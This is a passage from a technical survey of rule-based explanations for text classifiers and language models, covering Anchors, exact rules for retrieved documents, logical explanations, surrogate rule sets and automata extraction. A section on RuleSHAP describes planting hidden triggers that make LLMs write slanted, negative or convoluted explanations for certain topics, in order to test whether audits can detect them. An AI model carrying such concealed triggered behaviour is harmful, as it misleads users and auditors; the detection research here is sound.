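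One model labelled a review positive if it contained both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly picked both words. When a review contains "very" several times, however, the model needs only one copy, and the chance that all $m$ copies are removed at once is $(1/2)^m$. With four copies this chance is 6.25%, so a rule with "good" alone has a precision of 93.75%, which is too low, and the rule must also include "very". With five copies the chance is 3.1% and precision rises to 96.9%, so "very" drops out of the explanation even though the model still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software 100 times on each version of such a review and found that "very" mostly disappeared from the explanation at the fifth copy, as predicted.

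Anchors can also include words that the model ignores. The researchers proved that this never happens with an exhaustive search and exact precisions, but the actual software uses approximations. When they gave the word "indie" a weight of exactly zero, it still appeared in some anchors, which they attribute to the approximate search.

Lopardo and colleagues found that, for models that add up a weight for each word, Anchors first picks the word with the largest weight per occurrence. Suppose "good" has a weight of 1 and occurs five times, while "superb" has a weight of 3 and occurs once. "Good" contributes 5 to the total and "superb" only 3, but Anchors picks "superb" first. Each occurrence counts separately towards an anchor's length, so keeping one "superb" fixed preserves more of the total than keeping one "good" fixed. An anchor therefore doesn't always list the words that contributed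 most.

They checked this prediction by comparing real anchors with the words of highest weight. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The average overlap on three collections of reviews was 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for texts that the model had classified with less than 75% confidence. When a model is very confident, many different small sets of words are enough to keep its answer, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Results were similar for networks of 3 to 20 layers, with averages of 0.45 to 0.76 over all texts.

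This matters because accurate models are often very confident. If a review contains a dozen words of praise, an anchor may include any two of them, and a second run may produce a rule with another two. Both rules can be true, but neither is the only reason for the label. It is unclear how much of the analysis applies to transformers, since all of these models, including the networks, ignored word order.

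### What to put in place of a word

Precision depends on the replacement text, and no choice of text is neutral. The paper that introduced Anchors describes replacing words with similar ones, but Lopardo and colleagues found that the official software instead used either "UNK" or words suggested by BERT, an early transformer that can fill gaps in a sentence.

Replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it for a model that counts words, but a text full of such tokens may be unlike anything in a transformer's training. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) compared several ways of damaging texts. Special tokens generally reduced the models' accuracy most, particularly the token that marks a gap, while synonyms and other realistic changes tended to reduce it less. If a model's answer changes because the text has become gibberish, a good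 rule will fail the precision test. If the model happens to label gibberish positive, almost any rule for "positive" will pass.

Replacing words with BERT's suggestions instead of "UNK" avoids gibberish but changes what Anchors tests. When Lopardo and colleagues made this switch for 50 restaurant reviews, Anchors still tended to select the high-weight words, but it ran ten times slower and produced longer anchors. One likely reason for the longer anchors is that BERT can replace praise with criticism, while "UNK" only removes it. If "The food was lovely" can become "The food was awful", the rule has to protect more words to keep the label positive.

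Realistic text can also hide what the classifier reacts to. A language model filling the gap in "Los ___" will nearly always write "Angeles", so "Los" may pass as an anchor even if the classifier reacts only to "Angeles". The same can happen with the shop's review classifier, which reacts only to exclamation marks. If the program that writes the variations was trained on real complaints, it may add an exclamation mark to 97% of texts containing "refund". The word would then qualify as an anchor with a precision of 97%, although it does not affect the classifier's output.

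Strange variations are sometimes more informative than realistic ones. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked what animal was featured in a certain photograph, it correctly answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask that, but the answer shows how little of the question the model was using. Realistic variations are better for predicting what a model will do with next month's reviews, but they can fail to show what it responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues left the design of good variations as an open problem for their own method and every other method that alters the input.

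### Exact rules for retrieved documents

The problem is much smaller when the units are whole documents. A system that looks up documents before answering sometimes finds three and sometimes two, so removing one leaves an ordinary input. There are also few enough documents to try every combination, which is how Rorseth and colleagues get rules without exceptions.

Let $s$ be the set of retrieved documents, and let $O$ be the user's test of the answer, which equals 1 if the answer has the property of interest. Write $M(t)$ for the model's answer when it receives the question and only the documents in $t$. A retention rule for a group of documents $s'$ means that the answer has the property whenever all of $s'$ is present:

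$$\text{for every } t \subseteq s \text{ with } s' \subseteq t: \quad O(M(t)) = 1$$

An omission rule means that the answer has the property whenever all of $s'$ is absent:

$$\text{for every } t \subseteq s \text{ with } t \cap s' = \varnothing: \quad O(M(t)) = 1$$

In their running example, a chatbot with three documents recommends calcium supplements for Long COVID, which don't work. The eight possible inputs could give these answers:

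| Documents supplied | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | ineffective |
| 1, 2 | ineffective |
| 2, 3 | ineffective |
| 2 | ineffective |
| 1, 3 | effective |
| 1 | effective |
| 3 | effective |
| none | effective |

The first four rows establish the retention rule "if document 2 is present, the treatment is ineffective". The last four establish the omission rule "if document 2 is absent, the treatment is effective". The omission rule doesn't follow from the retention rule. If the model also recommended calcium supplements from memory when given no documents, the retention rule would still hold, but the omission rule would fail. No omission rule about effective treatments could then hold, since every omission rule covers the case with no documents.

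With $n$ documents there are $2^n$ combinations, so Rorseth and colleagues try to avoid testing them all. To find retention rules, their program starts with all the documents and works down to smaller groups. Suppose there are four documents and the answer lacks the property when the model receives 1, 2 and 3. Then no retention rule about documents 1 and 2 can hold, because it would cover that failed case. The same is true of every other group drawn from 1, 2 and 3, so the program can skip them all. It stops when no group of a given size passes.

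They measured the savings on questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each question should require two particular documents and the rest are distractors. One such question asks which chemical element is named after the physicist behind the theory of relativity. Ten documents give 1,024 combinations. With GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model, finding all retention rules for correct answers took about 500 runs, and finding all omission rules for incorrect answers took about 250. A version of the program that finds both in a single pass took about 750. If each answer takes under a second, the search takes minutes. Beyond ten documents, the number of runs soon becomes unmanageable, and users would have to merge documents into larger units or divide them into batches.

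If a model answered correctly exactly when it had both necessary documents, finding the retention rules would take 258 runs, because 256 of the 1,024 combinations contain both documents and two failed tests would eliminate the rest. Finding the omission rules would take 769. For the real model, retention took more runs than omission, so it was answering correctly in many cases where it should have lacked the information.

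Rorseth and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, some distractors were relevant after all. For example, documents about early Beastie Boys songs contained enough information to answer whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. Second, the model sometimes guessed correctly when the documents were insufficient, despite being instructed to answer "N/A", probably because it had learned the facts in training.

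A retention rule can be misleading when the model can answer from memory. If the model would answer correctly whatever documents it gets, the shortest true rule should have no conditions. But in these experiments the program recorded "N/A" for the case with no documents without running the model, which excludes this empty rule. The shortest remaining rules would each name one document, making it seem that the answer came from a document the model hadn't needed.

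Randomness was a smaller problem, at least for short factual questions. Rorseth and colleagues repeated the test with five documents on GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small models from 2025, and took a majority vote over up to ten answers. The extra answers barely changed how well the rules matched the expected ones. For all three models, nearly every omission rule found was expected, but many expected ones were missing. Nearly all the expected retention rules were found, but so were many unexpected ones, again because the models succeeded without the necessary documents.

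### Proving that some words are enough

Trying every combination of words is infeasible. Ten documents have only 1,024 subsets, but a 200-word text has $2^{200}$ subsets of words, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. If any of 20,000 words may stand in each position, there are about $10^{860}$ possible texts. The only way to cover them all is to reason about the model's arithmetic instead of running the model on each text.

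Researchers in logic have precise definitions for what such a proof should establish. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, summarises them. Take an input with values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and answer $c$. A set of positions $X$ is an abductive explanation if fixing those positions guarantees the answer:

$$\text{for all inputs } x: \quad \text{if } x_j = v_j \text{ for every } j \in X, \text{ then } f(x) = c$$

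A set $Y$ is a contrastive explanation if changing only those positions can produce a different answer:

$$\text{for some input } x: \quad x_j = v_j \text{ for every } j \notin Y, \text{ and } f(x) \ne c$$

Both definitions also require that removing any position from the set breaks the property. An abductive explanation shows why the model gave this answer, and a contrastive explanation shows why it didn't give another.

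For example, suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains "excellent" and at least one of "cheap" and "friendly". For a review that contains each of the three words once, the positive label has two abductive explanations, {excellent, cheap} and {excellent, friendly}. It also has two contrastive explanations, {excellent} and {cheap, friendly}, because changing every word in either set is enough to lose the positive label.

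Each abductive explanation here shares at least one word with each contrastive explanation. This must always be true, because if a set of fixed words shared none with some contrastive explanation, the words in that explanation could all be changed to get a different answer. The fixed words then wouldn't guarantee the answer. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave some set without an overlap. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

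This link gives a way to find the shortest abductive explanation. A program proposes a set of words, and a verifier either proves that the set is sufficient or returns a counterexample. In the review example, the search might run as follows:

1. The program proposes the empty set. The verifier finds a text with a different label in which all three words have changed.
2. The program proposes {cheap}, which overlaps with that counterexample. The verifier changes only "excellent" and gets a different label.
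3. The program proposes {excellent}, which overlaps with both counterexamples. The verifier changes "cheap" and "friendly".
4. The program proposes {excellent, cheap}. The verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

No single word overlaps with all three counterexamples, so no shorter explanation is possible.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applied this to networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. The verifiers had to check infinitely many inputs, because the proof covers a range of values for the numbers that represent each word.

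As a simplified example, suppose the score for "positive" is $2a - b$, where possible replacements let $a$ vary from 0.8 to 1 and $b$ from 0 to 0.5. The score then lies between 1.1 and 2. If any score above zero means "positive", this one calculation shows that the answer stays "positive" for every possible replacement. But the calculated range can be wider than the true one. If a network computes $a - a$, the result is always zero, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A verifier can reduce them by splitting the ranges into smaller pieces, but it then has more pieces to check.

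If a word can change into anything, the guarantee is often worthless, because replacing one word may be enough to reverse the network's prediction for a review. The only sufficient set is then the entire text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore allow only limited changes. In one version, each word can move a small distance in the network's numerical representation. In another, it can move within a box around the word and its nearest neighbours, which are words that the network represents similarly. Even small changes can make the full text the shortest explanation, as a distance of 0.1 did for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings".

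A proof still needs someone to choose the replacements, as Anchors does, but it removes the uncertainty from sampling. A set of words with such a guarantee has a precision of exactly 100% on every distribution of variations within the permitted region. La Malfa and colleagues report that anchors often lacked this guarantee, and their method can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it hold.

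It can also test for bias. Suppose a film's rating should not depend on the director's name. The program looks for a sufficient set of words that leaves the name out. If there is none, some permitted change to the name alone can reverse the rating.

### How far exact guarantees reach

La Malfa and colleagues worked with texts of up to 100 words and with fully connected and convolutional networks, which are older designs and far smaller than an LLM. Their search was often hard to complete when they allowed larger changes. To speed it up, they first looked for counterexamples that changed only a few words, since these narrow down the candidates faster.

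The difficulty of finding an abductive explanation varies greatly with the type of model. According to Marques-Silva, a program can find one for a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately as the tree gets larger. For random forests, which combine many trees, the task is hard in theory but usually manageable in practice. He classed neural networks as hard in both respects up to 2022, but by 2024 he described them as having "some practical scalability".

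That is modest progress, and Marques-Silva's classification doesn't single out transformers. Transformers are hard to analyze with ranges because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, which makes the ranges widen quickly. Nothing in his assessment suggests that proofs over free choices of words are close for models the size of current LLMs. He is a leading advocate of the logical approach and calls the idea of rigorous explanations from LIME or Anchors "a myth".

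He also describes an option that needs less computation and works for any model, including an LLM. The guarantee covers only a fixed sample, such as 10,000 reviews with the model's labels, instead of all possible inputs. A set of words is sufficient if every review in the sample that contains them has the same label. Finding one explanation without superfluous words then takes polynomial time. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every case in polynomial time.

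The logic is exact, but the guarantee ends with the sample, and a rule about a rare word may hold there by luck.

The document rules fit the same definitions. A shortest retention rule is an abductive explanation in which each position is a document that can be present or absent. Rorseth and colleagues could obtain exact rules for a commercial transformer because they made the set of possible inputs small enough to try in full. As a result, each rule holds only for one question, one set of documents, and the answers the model happened to give on those runs.

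### Sufficient conditions and the model's reasons

Even when a condition is proven sufficient for an answer, the model may not have used it to reach that answer. The "refund" anchor is an extreme case. *MAnchors* (2025) describes precision and coverage as together measuring how faithful an explanation is, but the "refund" rule could score well on both.

The "refund" rule passed only because the variations never separated the word from the exclamation mark. If the permitted changes include removing the exclamation mark while keeping "refund", the rule fails. More generally, Marques-Silva points out that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. A proven explanation with no superfluous words therefore can't include a word that the model ignores. For each word in it, there is some combination of permitted changes in which changing that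 word as well reverses the answer.

The reply does not work as well when an answer has several sufficient causes. For the review with "excellent", "cheap" and "friendly", the explanation {excellent, cheap} is true and contains no unnecessary words, but it leaves out "friendly", which may have influenced the model just as much. Listing all the abductive explanations would correct this omission, but for a long review full of praise, the list could be far too long to read.

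Such a list also cannot show how the model combines the words. Suppose one model checks for "excellent" and then for either "cheap" or "friendly", while another adds 2 points for "excellent" and 1 each for "cheap" and "friendly", and requires at least 3. The two models give the same labels to reviews that use each word at most once, so they have the same abductive and contrastive explanations for those reviews. These explanations are enough for someone who only wants to predict those labels, but predicting what the second model will do with "excellent, excellent" requires knowing that it adds points.

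## Rule sets that imitate a whole model

Anchors explain one answer at a time, and most cover only a small share of inputs. To describe a model's behaviour in general, researchers usually train a surrogate, a simple model such as a rule set that learns to imitate the complex one. A general description can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. Sushil and colleagues cite a rule-based system for pneumonia patients that linked a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered them.

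### The usual procedure

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Collect many texts, run the model on each and record its output.
2. Turn each text into a list of conditions that are true or false, such as whether it contains "refund".
3. Train a program to predict the model's output from these conditions, using a tree or a set of rules.
4. Prune the result by deleting conditions and rules that don't help.
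5. Measure fidelity on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The program learns from the model's outputs instead of the correct answers, so it should copy the model's mistakes too. This also makes training examples easy to produce, since nobody has to label texts by hand.

A decision tree is the simplest choice for step 3. The program tries each condition, splits the texts into those that meet it and those that don't, and keeps the split that leaves groups with the least mixed labels. A common measure of mixture for a group with a share $p$ of negative labels is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, which is zero when all labels agree. In the ten shop reviews, four labels are negative, so the mixture starts at 0.48. Splitting on "refund" lowers the average to 0.32, while the exclamation mark lowers it to zero, so the program picks the exclamation mark. In a larger example, the program would split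 each group again, and every path from the top of the tree to an end point would become one if-then rule.

However, many programs that prepare text for analysis remove punctuation. The tree would then split on "refund" instead of the exclamation mark and reach a fidelity of 80%. The result would not show that the real condition was missing from the list.

### Conditions chosen with the network's help

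Sushil and colleagues used the network they were explaining to help choose the conditions for their rules. Their newsgroup posts contained 30,346 different words, too many for a rule learner to search easily. For each word in a post, they calculated whether slightly increasing its value would raise or lower the probability of the topic the network predicted. They recorded only the direction of the change, scoring a word 1 if the probability would rise, −1 if it would fall and 0 if the word was absent. They then kept the 1,000 words whose scores were most informative about the topics.

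The rule learner, RIPPER, builds one rule at a time. It adds conditions until the rule fits one part of the data closely, then deletes conditions from the end as long as this reduces errors on another part. It sets aside the texts the finished rule covers and starts on the next rule. Under one resulting rule, a post is about electronics if the word "circuit" occurs and raises the probability of that topic. This rule was right for all 32 posts it covered.

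These conditions have two drawbacks. A reader can see whether "circuit" occurs in a post, but needs the network to find out whether the word counts for or against a topic. That direction also depends on the topic the network chose. If the network assigned a post to medicine, "circuit" would probably count as −1, so the condition already contains a hint about the answer it is supposed to predict.

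Sushil and colleagues seem to have measured the reported fidelity of 0.80 on the same posts they had used to fit the rules. The counts printed beside the electronics rules indicate this, since they add up to 1,579 posts, almost exactly the size of the test set, and reproduce the reported precision (264 of 298 posts, or 0.89). They also ran the learner with 50 random seeds and many settings and kept the best-scoring result, although other runs scored almost as well with partly different rules. They wanted the closest possible description of these particular outputs, which is a fair aim, but the result doesn't show how well the rules would predict the network's answers on new posts.

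### Words or grammar

A word rule covers only texts that contain the word. Binder, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules*, tried conditions about grammar and meaning, which apply more widely. They studied versions of BERT that mark individual words in customer reviews. In "The fish was good!", one version marks "fish" as the thing being reviewed and another marks "good" as the opinion.

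One of their rules was that an adjective is an opinion word if its grammatical subject is a proper noun. It covers "The Homeburger was huge" and "John is friendly", which would otherwise need separate rules, and it identified about 350 opinion words in restaurant reviews with a precision of 89%. Binder and colleagues generated candidate rules from one set of sentences, added those that improved the score on a second set, and measured fidelity on a third. These are their results for opinion words in restaurant reviews, with fidelity as an F-score:

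| Conditions | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of grammar or meaning | 15 | 65.9% |
| Specific words | 757 | 76.8% |
| Categories, plus relations between words | 1,787 | 69.9% |
| Specific words, plus relations between words | 5,627 | 81.7% |

BERT marked about 8% of all words as opinions, so marking every word would score about 15%. Fifteen short rules therefore capture a good deal of what BERT does. Matching BERT much more closely takes hundreds or thousands of rules, and the 757 word rules are in effect a dictionary, with entries such as "'flavorful' is an opinion word".

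Binder and colleagues suggest that categories with relations may be the best choice when readability and fidelity matter equally, because these rules use fewer distinct terms. This suggestion is hard to accept for these reviews, because the plain word list is less than half as long and has higher fidelity.

They also searched their rules for signs of discrimination by gender or origin and found none. This is weak evidence against bias, because a rule had to occur at least ten times in the training sentences and improve the overall score. A bias that affected only a handful of reviews would not have produced a rule.

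### Programs built from attributions that disagree

Attribution methods are another way to choose conditions. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, first compared seven such methods on BERT classifiers. The scores from most pairs of methods, averaged over many texts, had little or no correlation, even for the simple task of spotting spam in text messages. LIME and SHAP scores disagreed although both methods work by altering the input. Either some of the methods are unreliable, or each measures a different part of what BERT does.

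GELPE uses one attribution method at a time. It takes the 50 to 250 highest-scoring words for each category and adds pairs of these words that occur close together in a fixed order. It then trains a decision tree to predict BERT's answers from which of these words and pairs are present, and turns the tree into an ordered list of rules.

The choice of attribution method could have a large effect on fidelity. With 50 words per category, the rules for spam comments on YouTube reached a fidelity of 88% using words selected with LIME, but only 43% using words selected with SHAP. The learner and the texts were the same, so the difference came from the words that the rules could use in their conditions.

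The best fidelity was about 96% for tweets about protests in Baltimore, 94% for YouTube comments, 77% for tweets about the 2016 American election and 63% for tweets about Hurricane Sandy. The tweet tasks were harder because the classifiers had to recognise moral themes such as fairness or betrayal. For spam in text messages, always answering "legitimate" would give a fidelity of about 87%. Many of GELPE's programs scored between 86% and 88%, and the best reached 92%.

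Programs for harder tasks were also large. For the election tweets, 16 rules with about four conditions each had a fidelity of 68%. The best program reached 77% with 369 rules of about 18 conditions each. Agiollo and colleagues hoped that rules could replace BERT on cheap hardware, and the smaller programs were faster. But one program for tweets about Black Lives Matter took 0.235 seconds per tweet, about eight times as long as BERT on an ordinary processor.

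### Matching the next word

Classifiers choose from a few labels, while a language model chooses its next token from tens of thousands. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often simple patterns in the training data give the same next token as a transformer. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. Nguyen's rules look at up to seven preceding tokens and can keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. The probability of a next token $t$ is then a ratio of counts:

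$$R(t) = \frac{\text{times the pattern is followed by } t \text{ in the training data}}{\text{times the pattern occurs in the training data}}$$

For example, the pattern "the * dog" matches "the tired dog" and "the brown dog". If the pattern occurs 200 times and "barked" follows it 50 times, the rule gives "barked" a probability of 25%.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories. For 79% of the model's predictions on new stories, the closest rule had the same most likely next token. After "Roxy loved to", for instance, both predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb". The figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%.

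Nguyen got the 79% match on the stories by choosing the closest of several hundred rules separately for each prediction, after seeing what the model had predicted. A fixed procedure that always uses the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens found in the training data matched only 57% of the time. Much of this gap comes from choosing the rule afterwards. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules a description, since an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule applies.

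The matches are not just luck. Nguyen trained the model five times, with the stories in a different order each time. Where the five versions agreed, their predictions tended to be close to a rule. During training, predictions first came to resemble rules with short patterns, then moved away from these towards rules with longer ones. So the model seems to learn statistics of this kind, but which of them it uses at a given moment remains unexplained. Nguyen also considers it clear that leading LLMs do much more than apply such patterns, since writing a rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens.

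### RuleSHAP

Someone auditing a chatbot may want to know about broad habits, such as whether it oversimplifies controversial subjects. Rules that test for single words are little use for this, because two controversial subjects may have no words in common. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, instead describes each subject with scores. The paper, revised in 2026, introduces RuleSHAP, which combines an older rule learner, RuleFit, with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit.

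Sovrano had five LLMs explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each LLM also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties:

- how conceptually dense, technically complicated and interdisciplinary it is
- how common, socially controversial and unambiguous it is
- how much it varies between places and over time
- how positive, negative and neutral writing about it tends to be

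Dividing by 5 gives scores from 0.2 to 1. Other programs measured each explanation's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and the LLM rated it for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification. The rest of the method uses only these numbers. A typical rule might be that an LLM writes longer explanations when a topic's commonality is at most 0.5 and its positivity is above 0.5.

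RuleFit finds such rules in two stages. It first grows many small decision trees, each of which tries to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and takes every path through a tree as a candidate rule. It then predicts the output as a weighted sum of the rules that apply. Let $v_i$ be the measured output for topic $i$, such as the explanation's length, and let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if rule $j$ applies to that topic and 0 otherwise. RuleFit chooses the weights $w_j$ to minimise

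$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(v_i - \sum_j w_j X_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part measures the prediction errors. The second adds a penalty for every weight, so a rule that hardly improves the predictions gets a weight of zero and drops out. This technique is called sparse regression, or LASSO.

RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to direct both stages towards the properties that matter most. A property's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which one could add the properties. Suppose an LLM writes 600 extra characters when a topic is both uncommon and positive, but neither property has any effect alone. If "uncommon" comes first, it adds nothing and "positive" then adds 600. In the other order, "uncommon" adds the 600. Its Shapley value is therefore

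$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 600 = 300$$

and "positive" gets the same. Both receive credit, even though a test of either one alone would have found no effect.

Calculating Shapley values normally means changing one property and running the model again, but nobody can change how common a topic is. RuleSHAP therefore uses the model's output for a real topic whose scores are close to the altered ones. For each property, it takes the average size of the Shapley values over all topics, adds their standard deviation, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

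These importance values first affect the trees. At each level of a tree, RuleSHAP considers roughly one randomly drawn property, and important properties have a higher chance of being drawn. In the regression, it then changes the price of each rule's weight:

$$\alpha \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the average importance of the properties in rule $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If commonality has an importance of 0.4, positivity 0.3 and variation over time 0.02, a rule about commonality and positivity has an average of 0.35. A rule about commonality and variation over time averages 0.21, so its weight is penalized about 1.7 times as heavily. Finally, RuleSHAP ranks the surviving rules by the size of their weights. RuleFit's ranking also depends on how many inputs a rule covers, so it can rank a rare but genuine trigger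 much lower.

### Planted triggers

Nobody knows the true rules behind an ordinary LLM's habits, so Sovrano planted some. A program checked each topic's scores and added an instruction to the prompt when they met a certain condition. There were three versions of this program:

- Topics with a commonality of 4 or less got a one-sentence explanation, and the rest got several paragraphs.
- Uncommon topics with at least middling positivity got several paragraphs. If positivity was higher still, the LLM also had to write with a subjective, negative slant.
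- The last version kept the instructions of the second and added convoluted language for topics with an interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4.

Pairing each condition with the output measures it should affect gives 14 triggers, or 70 cases across the five LLMs. A method got full marks for a trigger if its top-ranked rule for that output had the right properties and thresholds. RuleFit ranked the true rule first in 22 of the 70 cases (an average score of 0.314), RuleSHAP in 40 (0.571), and a single decision tree in none.

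| Planted condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Thresholds joined by "and" | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Version with the broken range (1, 3 or 5) | 0.27 | 0.40 |

RuleFit's results got steadily worse as the triggers became more complex, while RuleSHAP's fell only for the last version. One reason is that a rule made of thresholds covers an unbroken range, so "1, 3 or 5" takes three separate rules. Most of RuleSHAP's advantage came from steering the trees. Its average score was 0.18 without that step and 0.47 without the change to the regression.

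The rule sets are still hard to read. RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per LLM, so an auditor has to rely on the ranking. Sometimes the ranking works well. For the length of GPT-4o's explanations under the last version, the planted rule ranked first, with 18 times the weight of the next.

In this test, a separate program checked the trigger conditions, and the LLM only followed the resulting instruction, such as to write one sentence. The LLM hadn't learned the triggers, so the test provides less evidence about learned behaviour than the phrase "triggers in LLMs" might suggest. The program also used the same scores that RuleSHAP later received, so RuleSHAP could always express the true rule. A habit acquired in training might depend on something that none of the eleven scores measures, or it might be a slight tendency without any threshold. The experiment therefore tests whether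 a method can find a rule when it is given the scores that the rule uses. RuleSHAP failed in 30 of 70 such cases, which suggests that it may also fail in harder ones, but its 40 successes don't show that it would recover a learned habit.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the LLMs without planted instructions. The paper lists the main patterns for four of them, and three of these wrote more readable explanations of common topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the study, Sovrano checked the main rules on topics not used to find them, and the effects went in the predicted direction about 97% of the time. This is good evidence of regular behaviour, at least in LLMs that were all more than two years old by the end of 2026.

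A further experiment supports the rules less convincingly. Sovrano took 173 topics for which a rule predicted subjective explanations and told the same Llama model to write objectively. Average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. But the instruction would probably have that effect on many other topics too, so the result shows that a rule can select where to intervene without showing that it identifies the cause of the subjectivity.

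### Policies of language models used as judges

The eleven scores were fixed in advance, but an auditor could instead derive the conditions from the model's own decisions. GloVE, a 2025 method by Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, does this for LLM judges, which grade other systems' answers. According to Sovrano, it starts with concept-based explanations of single verdicts, groups similar explanations, summarises each group and verifies the result. This produces a general policy for the judge, such as (to invent an example) "if an answer gives medical advice without a warning, rate it as harmful".

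Like GELPE, GloVE builds a general explanation out of local ones, but its conditions are concepts instead of words. This suits language models used as judges, whose verdicts rarely depend on one word. Any concept missing from the local explanations will also be missing from the general one. Sovrano left GloVE out of the comparison with RuleSHAP because no code was available, so it is unclear how well GloVE would have detected planted triggers.

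### Matching outputs through the wrong conditions

The main weakness of all these surrogates is that, like the "refund" rule, they can match a model's outputs with conditions the model never uses. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that when several words tend to appear in the same posts, their method may find only one of them. That word may not be the one that affects the network's output.

The problem is unusually easy to see with the planted triggers because their true conditions are known. Sovrano measured how well each method's top rule picked out the topics that had received an instruction, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, although RuleSHAP had ranked the exact rule first almost twice as often. So rules with the wrong properties or thresholds could select nearly the same topics as the right ones, and it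 would have been hard to distinguish them by their fidelity on those topics.

Several of these researchers are careful about what they claim. Binder and colleagues write that they "reconstruct" BERT's predictions and avoid the word "explain", since their rules don't establish causes. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them by changing the input. (MechaRule, a later method, starts from RuleSHAP's rules and looks for the neurons behind them.)

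Each replacement rule of Ribeiro and colleagues specifies a change to the input text. Their program rewords a sentence by translating it into Portuguese or French and back, and keeps the rewordings that turn the model's correct answer into a wrong one. It generalises each change into candidate rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. It then drops rules that alter the meaning too often, such as replacing every "What" with "Which", since that would produce "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules it selects a small set that causes many errors with little overlap, and a person makes the final check.

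Changing "color" to "colour" overturned 2.2% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about pictures, and changing "is" to "was" overturned 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct answers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to find such rules. The participants' own rules overturned about 3% of each model's correct answers. The program's rules overturned 14.2% for the picture model and 10.9% for the sentiment classifier, after the same people had removed the rules that changed the meaning. On average, the participants accepted fewer than 9 of 20 proposed rules for the picture model, so this check was necessary.

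Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules to repair the models, by applying them to the training texts and retraining both models with the reworded examples included. Errors on reworded inputs fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the picture model and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the sentiment classifier, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

If a model's answer changes when only "color" is changed to "colour", the spelling must have caused the change. A surrogate's rule doesn't come with this kind of evidence. But replacement rules describe only where a model's answers change, so they can't predict its answers in general, and many conditions in surrogates can't be edited so cleanly. For example, nobody can make air pollution an uncommon topic while keeping everything else about it the same. If an LLM writes more readable explanations of common topics, the cause may be that the topics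 are common, that they are less technical, or that the training data contained more simple texts about them.

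## Automata and programs recovered from trained networks

A surrogate can match a model's answers without following the same steps. Automata and programs describe steps, so recovering one from a trained network might explain how that network reaches its answers. Researchers began with recurrent networks, whose only record of the text so far is a list of numbers, updated after each symbol much as an automaton updates its state.

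### Grouping states

Older methods group similar lists of numbers and treat each group as one state. Suppose a network has learned to accept texts of "a"s and "b"s that contain an even number of "a"s, and its list has only one number. That number is near 0.9 after an even number of "a"s and near −0.8 after an odd number, so splitting the range at zero gives two groups. An "a" always moves the network to the other group and a "b" always keeps it in the same group, so the two groups are the two states of an automaton.

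Real networks have longer lists of numbers. In 1996 Omlin and Giles cut the range of every number into equal intervals, which was practical for their networks of eight numbers. With 50 numbers, even two intervals per number give $2^{50}$ groups, about $10^{15}$. Clustering similar lists produces far fewer groups, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters beforehand, and too few will merge states that the network treats differently.

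### Queries and counterexamples

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues found a way to add states only when the network's behaviour requires them. They used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular text is acceptable, and whether a proposed automaton is completely right. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* needs a counterexample, which is a text that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

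Running the network answers the first kind of question. For the network that checks for an even number of "a"s, five runs are enough to propose an automaton:

| Text | Network | Effect on the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accepts | Create the starting state, "even", which accepts |
| a | rejects | "a" leads to a new state, "odd", which rejects |
| b | accepts | "b" stays in "even" |
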